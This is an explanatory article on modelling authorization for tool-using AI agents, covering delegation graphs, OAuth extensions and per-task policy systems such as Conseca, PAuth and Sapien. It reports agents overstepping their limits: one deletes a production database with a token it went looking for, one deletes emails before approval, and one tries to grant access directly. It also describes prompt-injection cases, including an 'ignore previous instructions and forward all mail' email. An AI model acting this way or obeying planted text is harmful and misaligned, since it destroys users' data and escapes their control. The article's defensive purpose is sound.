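# Semantic models of authorization for AI agents: representing user intent, permissions and tool effects

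## What an agent's authorization has to settle

Authorization for AI agents is the problem of deciding whether a user has permitted the action an agent is about to take. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are outside functions that search an inbox, query a database, run code or move money. To use these tools, the agent holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that a mail server or a bank accepts. A valid credential is enough for an action to go through, but it contains no information about whether anyone asked for that action.

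Most of the vocabulary that computer security uses for controlling programs carries over to agents, but its assumption that a program's task is known in advance does not. An administrator can list in advance which files a payroll program may open, because the program only does payroll. A general-purpose agent does whatever its user asks, and the same transfer of money can be what the user wants in one task and theft in another. A semantic model of authorization formally describes what the decision to allow an action depends on: the user's request, the permission that the request gives, the origin of the data behind the action, and the change that the action makes in the world.

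### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a user types "refund the person who sent me money last week" to an assistant that can reach a bank account. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a system for checking agents' actions. The assistant needs two tools, list_transactions, which returns the account's payment history, and send_money, which makes a transfer. In a hypothetical version of the case, Dana sent the user $120 on Tuesday of last week, and nobody else paid in that week. The history also holds an older payment whose memo, the free text that a payer can attach, contains a planted instruction to send all refunds to a stranger's account.

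The agent works in a loop run by a control program called the harness. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured output containing a tool name and arguments. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the model's context, and prompts the model again, until the model reports that the task is complete. Here the first call is list_transactions, and the second should be send_money with Dana as the recipient and 120 as the amount. The user typed neither the name nor the amount, so the agent has to take both from the payment history, and the same text contains the stranger's account number.

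A reference monitor is a component between the model and its tools that checks every tool call against a policy (a machine-readable statement of what the agent may or may not do) before the call runs, then allows or refuses it. The monitor is only useful if nobody can tamper with it, no call can bypass it, and it is small enough for people to examine thoroughly. In Sapien, a refusal goes back to the agent, which can then try something else. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the model's choice of a tool call as an input to the authorization decision, not as the decision itself. They include reading as well as writing, since a call that only fetches private data still needs someone's permission.

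### Identity, capability and authorization

When the call to send_money reaches the bank, the bank authenticates the caller by verifying that the token is genuine and belongs to this customer's agent. The token also has a capability, the range of actions it makes possible, which here might be any transfer up to the account balance. Authorization is the narrower question of whether the customer's request permits this transfer, to this person and in this amount.

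An agent that pays the stranger passes the identity check and stays within its token's capability, so neither check prevents the payment. Surapani and colleagues therefore ask whether the correct principal authorized the specific action, within the intended scope and in the current context, rather than whether the agent holds a credential. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts in a decision. The user is a principal, and so is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, which may forbid something that a user requests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, name three limits that an agent should not exceed: the user's intent, the privileges of its tools, and the organisation's policy. These limits may not coincide.

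A request is what the user asked for in words, which may differ from what they intended because people misspeak. If the user meant a friend who paid three weeks ago but typed "last week" by mistake, the refund to Dana falls within the request, but the user did not want it. Tiffany and colleagues leave such mistakes outside the scope of their system and recommend a separate confirmation step for risky actions.

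### Older principles and newer failures

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the rights the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set it out in 1975, chiefly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies, ran into mismatched credentials while doing a routine task in a staging (test) environment. Notebookcheck reports that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume and looked for a token that would let it do so. According to a summary on the news aggregator bubbles.town, the token it found was meant for adding and removing web domains but could also delete production storage. One call then removed the live database and its backups, which took nine seconds according to the company's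 founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The details come largely from him, but his emphasis seems right, because a token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion.

Complete mediation, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, requires a check on every access to every object. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes a woman in San Francisco who returned a swimsuit and asked her shopping agent for alternatives. The agent chose a bikini and gave her a link for confirming the order. By her account she did not confirm it, but the order went through anyway. She thinks the approval step applied to credit cards, while this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the designers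 left one means of payment unchecked.

A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had a licence to write files in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one of them named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler drew its authority from both the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Patching the access rules did not help much, because every exception Tymshare added opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program.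 When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The same confusion is worse in language models because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, in order to redirect its actions. Invariant Labs describes an email that looks ordinary except for a line telling any AI assistant summarizing it to ignore its previous instructions and forward all the user's mail. The agent has access to the mailbox and the attacker doesn't, so Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an attacker uses the user's authority through untrusted content. The memo in the payment history is also a prompt injection.

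Overreach occurs when an agent goes beyond what the user authorized without an attacker causing it to. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting them anyway. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and the agent apparently lost her instruction to wait when it compressed the much larger real inbox to fit its working memory. The article also reports a study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2 per cent of test runs. Because the tests were constructed, this figure does not estimate how often agents overreach in everyday use. Only a count is available for incidents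 outside such tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intent in its database by May 2026, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*.

A defence against prompt injection may not stop an agent from overreaching. Software that detects planted text in a memo would have found nothing in Yue's case, because the only instruction that mattered was her own, which the agent had lost.

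### What a list of tools leaves open

The simplest policy for the refund allows only the tools that the task needs. It follows another piece of advice from Saltzer and Schroeder, to refuse by default and grant access only for a stated reason. An agent under this policy cannot forward anyone's email, but it can still misuse the tools it is allowed to call.

| Proposed call | Policy naming the two tools | The user's request |
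|---|---|---|
| list_transactions | allows it | covers it |
| send_money to Dana, $120 | allows it | covers it |
| send_money to Dana, $1,200 | allows it | does not cover it |
| send_money to the stranger, $120 | allows it | does not cover it |
| send_money to Dana, $120, a second time | allows it | does not cover it |
| send_email to anyone | blocks it | does not cover it |

A policy that only lists the permitted tools lets any amount go to any account. Tiffany and colleagues make this objection to tool lists in general. They add that fixed limits on the arguments would not solve the problem either, because the agent learns the right recipient and amount only after reading the history. To distinguish the second row of the table from the three below it, a model of authorization has to represent the answers to six questions.

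- On whose authority does the agent act? The account is the user's, so the user can direct a payment from it. Whoever wrote the memo is a principal for nothing here, however official the wording.
- For which request? The call that refunds Dana would be theft if the user had asked only for a summary of an inbox.
- On which object, and in what amount? Dana's account and $120 are part of the permission, even though the request mentions neither.
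- On the strength of which data? A flat ban on using retrieved data would make the refund impossible. The record of who paid, how much and when may fill in the blanks that the user left, while the text of a memo may not choose the recipient.
- With what effect? An effect is what a call reads, changes, sends or destroys outside the model. Reading the history leaves the balance alone and a transfer does not, and a tool under some other name, for scheduling payments say, could empty the account just as well.
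- Until when? The permission should lapse once Dana has her money, or a repeated call pays her twice. Mint describes a reviewer who had set a permission in Meta's Muse agent to "Always" and believed that it would still consult him about offers. It accepted $600 for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call in similar terms: the chain of principals, the operation, its target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of provenance (where data came from). They offer this list as a common vocabulary, not a formal semantics. It has no separate entry for the effect, so the operation's name has to serve as the description of what the operation does.

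### How researchers test a defence

AgentDojo, a common benchmark, simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and an online bank. Its first version, described in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 such pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models through the benchmark. Each test case places the attacker's text where untrusted content would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the user's task is complete and whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as a transfer of money. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without an attack.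 Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Neither number means much alone, since a system that blocks every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A low attack success rate can also result from incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often followed the planted text but failed to complete the attacker's task. They also warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack, so a low rate against fixed wording is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who adapts to it. Attack success rate also leaves out overreach that no attacker prompted, such as an agent refunding Dana twice.

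### Six places to put the decision

Researchers disagree about where a system should make the authorization decision, and their proposals fall into six groups. In the first, the user gives the agent a credential with limited rights, much as people grant OAuth scopes to apps, and the service refuses any request outside them. The second derives a new policy from each user request, usually by having a language model write it before the agent starts work, and a reference monitor enforces it. The third bases permission on where the data in a call came from, so that a stranger's memo cannot supply the recipient of a payment. The fourth attaches permissions to effects, so that a spending limit holds whichever tool spends the money. The fifth leaves the decision to the moment of action, when either the model uses its own judgement or the user approves each risky step. The sixth and most ambitious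 would represent permission, context and action in one shared model, so that a single check could settle all six questions.

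## Rights passed from a person to an agent

One way to model authorization is as a relation between principals, in which an agent has no rights of its own and a person passes it some of theirs. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, it may pass on no more rights than it received. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. Banks, mail providers and employers already run software that records who may do what, so they could add agents to those records.

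In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a failure that delegated rights should prevent. His team was testing an assistant that files requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, and with no attacker involved, the agent skipped the request form and tried to grant the access directly. An agent running under a shared administrator account could have granted it, and the log would have shown only that account. The system would refuse the attempt if the agent had its own identity and only the right to file requests.

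### OAuth tokens and what they leave out

OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets people give one app limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. An authorization server asks the user for consent and issues a token to the app, which in this case is the agent. The agent presents the token to the service that holds the data. The token lists scopes, which are labels for kinds of access such as email.send or files.read.

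These labels cannot describe the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that email.send does not specify the recipient or the purpose, and files.read does not specify which documents the agent may open or when the job is over. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, so the token cannot reflect later changes in circumstances. Each further delegation from one agent to another requires another nested token.

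Two published extensions fill part of the gap. Token Exchange (RFC 8693) lets an agent act for a user under its own identity and records both identities, so a service can distinguish the agent's call from the user's. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replace the short label with structured details, so a request can name one action on one resource. In the refund example, the bank could use the first to record that the assistant paid Dana on the user's behalf, and the second to limit the token to a transfer of $120 to Dana's account. Neither standard determines what a user is entitled to delegate, which Vuppala leaves to the organisation. Both services also need a shared vocabulary for the structured details, and something has to translate the user's sentence into them. According to Surapani and colleagues, no standard supplies the vocabulary or the translation.

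Designers can make a grant very narrow. In Biometric Update, Vuppala imagines an employee, Emily, who asks an agent for view access to one dashboard. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only permitted action, submitting one request for view access. It accepts a matching submission once. If the reply is lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of opening a second request. The same rule on send_money would stop an agent from refunding Dana twice when a reply is lost.

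The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting agents to tools, has adopted some of this. Its July 2026 revision lets an agent start with few scopes and ask for more when a server refuses a call because a scope is missing. The rules cover the connection between the agent's software and a tool server, but not what happens when the agent passes work to another agent.

### Five layers and two graphs

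Surapani and colleagues describe longer chains using five layers of principals: the user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tool endpoints (the services that carry out the calls). Authority starts with the user, within the operator's policy, and should shrink as it passes down the layers. The layers order principals by authority, but delegation need not follow a single line, since one agent may delegate to several others whose work later merges.

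In their worked example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The main agent gives a sub-agent a search tool and a payment tool. When the sub-agent tries to pay, the seven elements the survey records for every call have these values.

| Element | Value when the sub-agent pays |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals | user, operator, main agent, booking sub-agent |
| Operation | charge a credit card |
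| Target | the payment service |
| Arguments | $847, the user's stored card, the airline |
| Delegated scope | a flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, at most $1,500 |
| Time and session | session began three minutes ago, no earlier payment |
| Provenance | the user's request, the delegation record, search results with $847 as the lowest fare |

A reference monitor with all of this could check the amount and destination before the charge, and the user could later trace the charge back to the request. Existing standards supply only parts of it. The sub-agent can prove its identity to the payment service, and a scope can sometimes cap the amount. But the token does not record the chain of delegation from the user to the sub-agent, and the survey found no standard way to withdraw the payment right if the user cancels halfway through.

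The survey separates the delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who gave it to them, from the provenance graph, which records where each piece of content came from and where it may go. Tool endpoints such as an inbox or a payment history appear in both graphs because the agent needs permission to read them and they contain text that strangers wrote.

In one of the survey's examples, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking the agent to send salary information to an outside address. The agent proposes a call to the personnel system and then an email. The monitor refuses both because the user delegated only permission to read a calendar and because the calls derive from untrusted text, so it does not have to recognise the line as an attack. The delegation graph alone would have been enough to block these calls. It helps less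 with the refund, where the task needs send_money, so a payment to the stranger uses a right that the user did delegate. Only the provenance graph shows that a memo supplied the account number.

### Permissions as relationships

Ibrahim and Li work out the delegation graph in detail. They start from relationship-based access control, in which a person's permissions follow from their relationships to things. For example, Bob may read a document because he is a viewer of the folder that contains it. Google's Zanzibar works this way, as does OpenFGA, the open-source software Ibrahim and Li use. Each stored fact links an object to a subject through a named relation, such as (folder1, viewer, Bob). To decide whether Bob may read a document, the software looks for a path through these facts.

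They add agents, sessions and scopes to the graph. A session is one live run of an agent. A scope here is an area of an organisation, such as a department or a project, and so differs from an OAuth scope. Four new relations connect them:

- *delegatee* links a person or an agent to an agent that may act for them, optionally under a condition such as an expiry time;
- *actor* links a session to the agent running in it;
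- *holder* links a scope to the sessions active in it;
- *in_scope* links a folder or other resource to its scope.

Suppose Bob delegates to agent1 for an hour, agent1 has a session in the engineering scope, and the folder belongs to engineering. Agent1 may then view the folder. It loses access when the hour is up or when someone removes its session from the scope.

A company does not have to rewrite its existing rules for this. The framework keeps each permission as it stands and adds a second way to satisfy it:

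*who may view = everyone who could already view, plus every agent that is both active in the folder's scope and reachable by delegation from a person who may view.*

To find the reachable agents, the software starts from each person who may view the folder. It follows the delegatee links to that person's agents, then to the agents of those agents, ignoring any link whose condition fails. The links can lead only to agents, which keeps the search small. If Bob loses access to the folder, the search no longer starts from him, so agents whose access depended on his lose it too.

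Ibrahim and Li prove that the addition changes no existing principal's access. They also prove that whenever the system allows an agent to use a permission on an object, there is a person for whom three things hold:

1. the person has that permission under the original rules;
2. an unbroken chain of currently valid delegations runs from the person to the agent;
3. the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the object.

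This theorem limits an agent to what some person may do within the scope, but it does not prove that each delegation is narrower than the one before. In the framework's coding example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives a document reader the right to view files and a coding agent the right to change a repository. A design document contains an instruction to push code to production, and the reader's attempt to follow it fails because its delegation covers only reading. But the framework's delegatee links join two parties without specifying a permission. If Alice may also write in the same scope, the reader's writing meets the three conditions too, so the read-only restriction must come from a condition that someone attaches to the link. Ibrahim and Li leave each field of use to define what counts as narrower, and list a formal treatment as future work.

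To measure speed, they generated data modelled on Google Drive and Slack and timed checks of the same permissions with and without agents. In the largest Drive case, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored facts, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, about 30 per cent longer than without agents. The mean check took 2.2 times as long, because some checks became much slower. A company could probably tolerate this delay. The experiments included no attacks or agent tasks, so they do not measure how many unauthorized actions the checks would stop or how much legitimate work they would block.

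### A token with the user's confirmation inside

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a token that would contain evidence of what the user agreed to. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. In its example, a user tells an agent to "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night." The agent turns this into a machine-readable rule that allows transactions of up to $50 and sends the rule to the authorization server. On a page the server controls, the user sees an offer to add items under $50 to the cart until 23:59 and clicks to confirm.

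The server then signs a token that contains the text the user saw, the click and its time, the verified identities of the user and the agent, an expiry time and a reference to the rule. An audit trail is meant to document how the system interpreted the request, including how it turned "cheap" into $50. To delegate, the agent must return to the server, which must confirm that the new operation is strictly narrower than the original before it issues a second token. The draft offers several ways to check this, from a hierarchy of prepared policies to a simple comparison of scope labels. The server adds a signed entry to the delegation chain for each delegation, so agents cannot fabricate the chain themselves.

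The user confirms a sentence, but the shop's server enforces a rule, which in the draft's example checks only the transaction amount, not the cart or the number of items. The signature is good evidence of what the user saw and clicked, but it does not establish that the rule means the same as the sentence. Surapani and colleagues similarly distinguish proving that the holder of a key signed something, which cryptography does reliably, from proving that a person intended a specific result, which remains an open problem.

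The proposal is a working document, not a standard. The March 2026 revision of *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, 2026) gives an expiry date of 17 September 2026, and the draft's history page (IETF, *Agent Operation Authorization*, 2026) listed nothing newer at the start of September. Unless a later revision followed, the draft has lapsed. The work continued in July with *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an informational draft that combines policies, evidence of consent and delegation through several agents, and expires in January 2027.

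### Ten payments under the limit

Suppose a user delegates send_money to an agent with a limit of $500 per payment, and the agent makes ten payments of $499. The monitor allows each payment because it is under the limit, and $4,990 leaves the account. A limit of $1,000 on the total would stop the third payment, because it would bring the total to $1,497. To apply that limit, the monitor has to keep a running total outside the token, because a signed token's contents do not change as the agent spends.

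Attenuation, the rule that an agent can only pass on rights no broader than its own, does not limit how much sub-agents can spend in total. An agent with a budget of $1,000 could give ten sub-agents $400 each. Each grant is narrower than the agent's own, but together the sub-agents could spend $4,000. To stay within $1,000, they would all have to draw on one shared balance, and if they belonged to different companies, the companies would have to agree on who maintains it.

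Surapani and colleagues describe a gap they call aggregation bounds, which concerns accumulated information. This is harder to limit than money, which can be counted. An assistant with permission to read a calendar, a location history, an inbox and a list of contacts can combine them and infer relationships that no single source reveals. Database researchers have long known a version of this problem, in which someone extracts a protected fact through a series of queries that each look safe. Their remedies, such as auditing the queries or adding noise to the answers, do not transfer directly to an agent that combines different kinds of text. Software that tracks the flow of information can identify the sources behind an output, but it cannot measure how much the output reveals.

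The survey rates ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements, and aggregation is the only requirement that no family fully meets. Two of its authors made these ratings from 89 selected sources, so they may have missed something, but their reasoning is persuasive. To limit aggregation, someone has to specify how much a task entitles an agent to learn, and neither an OAuth scope nor a delegatee link expresses that.

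### Who may pay, and for what

One advantage of delegated rights is that a person answers for every action an agent takes. Many companies lack this accountability. In an industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite with caution, only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Delegation also makes it possible to stop an agent quickly. In the relational framework, deleting one delegation cuts off every agent that depends on it at the next check. OAuth tokens are less effective for this because they usually expire at a set time, whether or not the task is finished, and revoking them does not reliably take effect across organisations.

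Many of the mechanisms for passing rights to agents already exist. An IETF draft (2026) argues for applying widely deployed standards to agents rather than inventing new protocols. A service can enforce delegated rights regardless of why an agent made a call. For example, Vuppala's application should reject the assistant's attempt to grant access, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning led to it.

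Delegation does not protect the refund, because it determines who may use send_money but not whether a particular payment serves the request. A Rich Authorization Request that named Dana would block a payment to the stranger, but nobody can write it until the agent has read the payment history, and by then the planted memo may have influenced the name the agent proposes. The same problem arises with the flight to Tokyo, even without an attacker. The user asked for the cheapest ticket, but a $1,500 limit also allows a $1,400 ticket when a cheaper one is available.

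Surapani and colleagues applied their requirements to an MCP server with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform and a hypothetical workflow between two organisations. None of the three showed that authority narrows at each step, limited accumulated information or traced actions across organisations. The survey attributes all of these failures to the fact that the components pass one another a credential but not a task.

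## Permission derived from the user's request

An organisation delegates rights to an agent before the agent has a task, so the rights have to be broad enough for many tasks. Another view is that the user's request is itself the grant, so someone who asks for a refund has authorized only that refund. On this view, a system should write a new policy for each request and discard it once the agent has finished. The agent's credential only sets an outer limit on what any request can authorize.

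A reference monitor cannot enforce a user's request directly, because the request is a sentence and the monitor works from rules. The systems researchers have built differ mainly in who translates the request into rules and in how much of a task those rules can describe.

### Conseca: a policy for each task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed Conseca, a framework that uses a language model to write a security policy for each user request. They argue that each request needs its own policy because the same action can suit one request and not another. Ideally, in their view, a security expert would write each policy as the request arrived, but this is impractical.

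This model, the policy generator, is separate from the agent. It receives the user's request, the documentation for the tools, and trusted context, meaning information that the developer considers safe from attackers. In the prototype, trusted context consisted of users' names and email addresses, the categories of their emails, the names of files and folders, and the date and time. The generator never receives the contents of an email or a file. For each tool function, it writes whether the agent may call the function, what conditions the arguments must meet, and a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then checks every proposed call against these conditions and, if it refuses the call, returns the reason to the agent.

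In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy forbids deletion and lets the agent send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com, and the subject contains the word "urgent". An incoming email cannot change these conditions, because the checking code only compares strings. But the conditions only roughly match the request. The check would block an ordinary reply to a colleague's urgent message with the subject "Server down", and it would allow an email to the wrong colleague if the subject contained "urgent".

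Developers can get a tighter policy by trusting more context. If the policy generator can see a list of email addresses, it can limit the agent to Alice's team instead of everyone at the company. But an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction, so each addition may give an attacker another way to influence the generator.

Tsai and Bagdasarian state two limits on their approach. A policy can be no better than the generator's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the steps the task requires. And because the generator cannot read untrusted content, it cannot predict actions that depend on that content, as when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The second limit applies to the refund, since the generator cannot determine that the payer was Dana.

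The prototype ran 20 file and email tasks on a Linux computer, five times each. On average, the agent completed 14 tasks with no policy, 12 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian also placed an email in the inbox with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The fixed permissive policy did not prevent inappropriate forwarding. Conseca prevented it in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. These results are preliminary, and the test included only one planted email.

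According to an undated UMass Amherst notice, *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud now uses the design in a policy engine that checks tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules. Google Cloud's setup guide, *Configure semantic governance policies*, describes how an operator writes these rules in English for an agent or a tool, for example to require a particular carrier for shipments within the United States. The rules apply across requests, so they are closer to a standing company policy than to the original proposal's single-task policies.

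### From the user's words to an enforceable record

A generated policy is an interpretation of the request and can be wrong. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, separate the stages at which an error can enter. Expressed intent is the request as the user typed it. Inferred intent is a model's or parser's interpretation of the request. Authorized intent is the part of that interpretation that the organisation's existing rules allow. The operational intent certificate is the short-lived record that a gateway (a server between the agent and the organisation's data) enforces. None of these terms refers to what the user privately wanted.

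The certificate contains a hash of the request, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It identifies the user, app and session, and lists the allowed and forbidden kinds of action, the limits on records and effects, a confidence score and an expiry time. A final field sets the most that the gateway may do with a matching call, such as running it immediately or only preparing a draft for someone to review.

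Suppose an agent's credential permits both reading and bulk export, and the user asks it to show the current period's records and summarize any anomalies. The certificate allows reading and summarizing records from that period. The gateway removes the export tool from the model's tool list and blocks any export call the model still makes. Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user wants to see duplicate records and then delete one, the first certificate covers only the search. The gateway issues another for the deletion after the user has chosen a record.

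A certificate can narrow the agent's existing rights but never widen them, because every call must also pass the organisation's own rules. This holds even when the model that wrote the certificate has misread the request. Keeping the agent within the request is harder, and Zhu and Wang's proof that the gateway does so assumes that the certificate is no broader than the request and that the gateway never underestimates what a tool will do.

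Their evaluation suggests that the assumption about certificates often fails. When they wrote the reference certificates themselves, for 176 synthetic test cases, no unjustified high-risk tool or action got through. When language models wrote the certificates, in end-to-end runs that included 306 trials on 34 synthetic tasks, the gateway accepted actions outside the request in 9 to 27 per cent of the attack or mismatch cases. All of these actions were drafts that never ran. The certificates do not fully explain this, because the underlying gateway already turned risky changes into drafts and had completed no unsafe action in the 176 cases even without certificates. Correcting the models' certificates by rule removed the remaining errors but substantially reduced the amount of useful work completed.

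### PAuth: services that work out the expected call

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes more literally the idea that the request is the grant. In its proposed system, PAuth, a user who submits a task authorizes exactly the calls needed to carry it out faithfully. Each service, such as a bank or a shop, checks for itself whether an incoming call is one of these, rather than trusting the agent, which an attacker may control.

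Their running example is a request to pay a quarter of the user's Citi balance from a Chase account. It proceeds as follows.

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the agent cannot alter it, and the agent's software sends it to both banks with descriptions of the available tools.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs this program.
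3. Ordinary code extracts from the program only what determines the call that the bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice. Chase's slice is `Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4)`.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed envelope, a data structure that pairs the value with the computation that produced it, here `Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)`.
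5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4, and compares the result with the proposed amount.

The amounts match, so Chase makes the transfer. If the agent had proposed $101, or $100 to any other account, Chase would not have relied on the request and would have asked the user about that specific payment. The agent cannot forge a different balance because it does not have Citi's signing key, and it cannot change the formula because Chase derived it on its own.

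A condition in the request becomes a condition in the slice. If the user wants the payment made only when the balance exceeds $1,000, Chase checks the signed balance against that figure before it calculates the amount. It would accept a payment of $300 if the balance were $1,200, but no payment if the balance were $400.

Unlike a token, a slice can specify how to find a recipient whom nobody has named yet, such as Dana. In one test task, the user asks the agent to refund $10 that a friend has just sent. The bank's slice searches the ten most recent transactions, selects the first incoming payment of $10, and requires the refund to go to that payment's sender. It does not use the text of any memo.

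A slice can also express a comparison. In another task, the agent must buy the cheapest item under $80. The bank pays only the cart's total, and only after checking the shop's signed records of the product list, the cheapest price and the addition to the cart. A similar rule for the flight to Tokyo would block a $1,400 ticket when a cheaper one was available.

Some values cannot be calculated this way. If the user wants a message sent to the third address in a contacts file, the mail service's slice contains a placeholder that no address can match, so the service has to ask the user. The agent can avoid the interruption by reading the file first and submitting a rewritten task with the address filled in and highlighted. The user then has to notice if the address is wrong.

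It is less clear how PAuth would stop a correct call from running twice. Sharma and colleagues say that no permission should remain after the task, but the check they describe compares a call's values with the slice and does not count earlier matches. They leave it to the services to separate sessions. A bank would probably need its own safeguard against refunding Dana twice.

### AuthBench and its assumptions

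To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, which has 100 legitimate tasks. They adapted 95 from AgentDojo and wrote five shopping tasks that involve both a store and a bank. After replaying each task's legitimate calls, they issued adversarial ones, 634 in total, that changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task did not need, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and paused each of the 634 adversarial calls to ask the user for permission. The results were the same on OpenClaw, a separate agent platform where the services exchanged signed envelopes over a network.

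The perfect acceptance rate applies to tasks that the researchers had rewritten to fill in missing details. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left out a necessary value or referred to a file or message for it. In one original task, for example, the agent has to check and update next month's rent payment, and the rewritten version adds that the new amount is 1,200. Outside a benchmark, the user or the agent would have to supply such details. Answering a question in 29 per cent of tasks is still less of a burden than approving every call, since 44 of the tasks need at least three calls and 26 need at least five.

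PAuth also assumes that the user reads each task carefully before signing it, that each service reports its own data truthfully, and that the services' models translate correctly. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main runs. Three other models made no errors on the subsets they were tested on, and two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favours their method, because the tasks are mostly unambiguous and all the necessary tools are available.

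They argue that translation errors would rarely be dangerous. A slice requires exact values, so a mistake will usually block a legitimate call, and it would let an attacker's call through only if it happened to produce the attacker's account number or amount. This argument is persuasive for recipients and amounts but less so for conditions. If Chase's model overlooked the instruction to pay only when the balance exceeds $1,000, the bank would send the right fraction to the right account even when the balance was too low and the user wanted no payment.

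Adoption would require changes at many companies. Every participating service has to run a language model, which cost roughly $0.002 to $0.04 per task in the tests, and see the full text of the user's request. An organisation could instead place a trusted proxy in front of services that do not participate. The proxy would hold the OAuth tokens and do the checking, but security would then depend on it.

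### Sapien: policies over sequences of calls

Sapien keeps the checking next to the agent, so it needs no cooperation from banks or shops. Two of the four people who wrote Sapien had also written Conseca, and Sapien addresses a weakness they had pointed out in the earlier system. Conseca judged each call separately, although sending one email may be harmless when sending a hundred is not. It also could not use what the agent learned along the way. A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls and can refer to the results of earlier calls.

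The policy language extends regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in text, by using tool calls in place of characters. A dot between two calls means the first must come before the second. A plus sign marks a choice, an asterisk allows repetition, and a double bar allows the steps of two subtasks to be interleaved. Writing `@x` after a call saves its arguments and result under the name x. A later call can include a predicate, a short Python function that compares a proposed argument with the saved results and returns true or false. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy fixes the vendor as Acme and uses a predicate to check the amount against the invoice the agent has read.

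Two further features cover requests that code cannot fully specify in advance. One is deferral, which leaves part of the policy for Sapien to fill in during the task. If Bob asks the agent to do the tasks on his online to-do list, the initial policy permits only one call, to fetch the list. Sapien then passes the list's text to the policy generator, which writes a policy for those tasks. In Tiffany and colleagues' example, the tasks are to forward an invoice to accounting and to email Alice a summary of some notes. The new policy allows those two emails, each to a fixed recipient, and the reading needed to prepare them.

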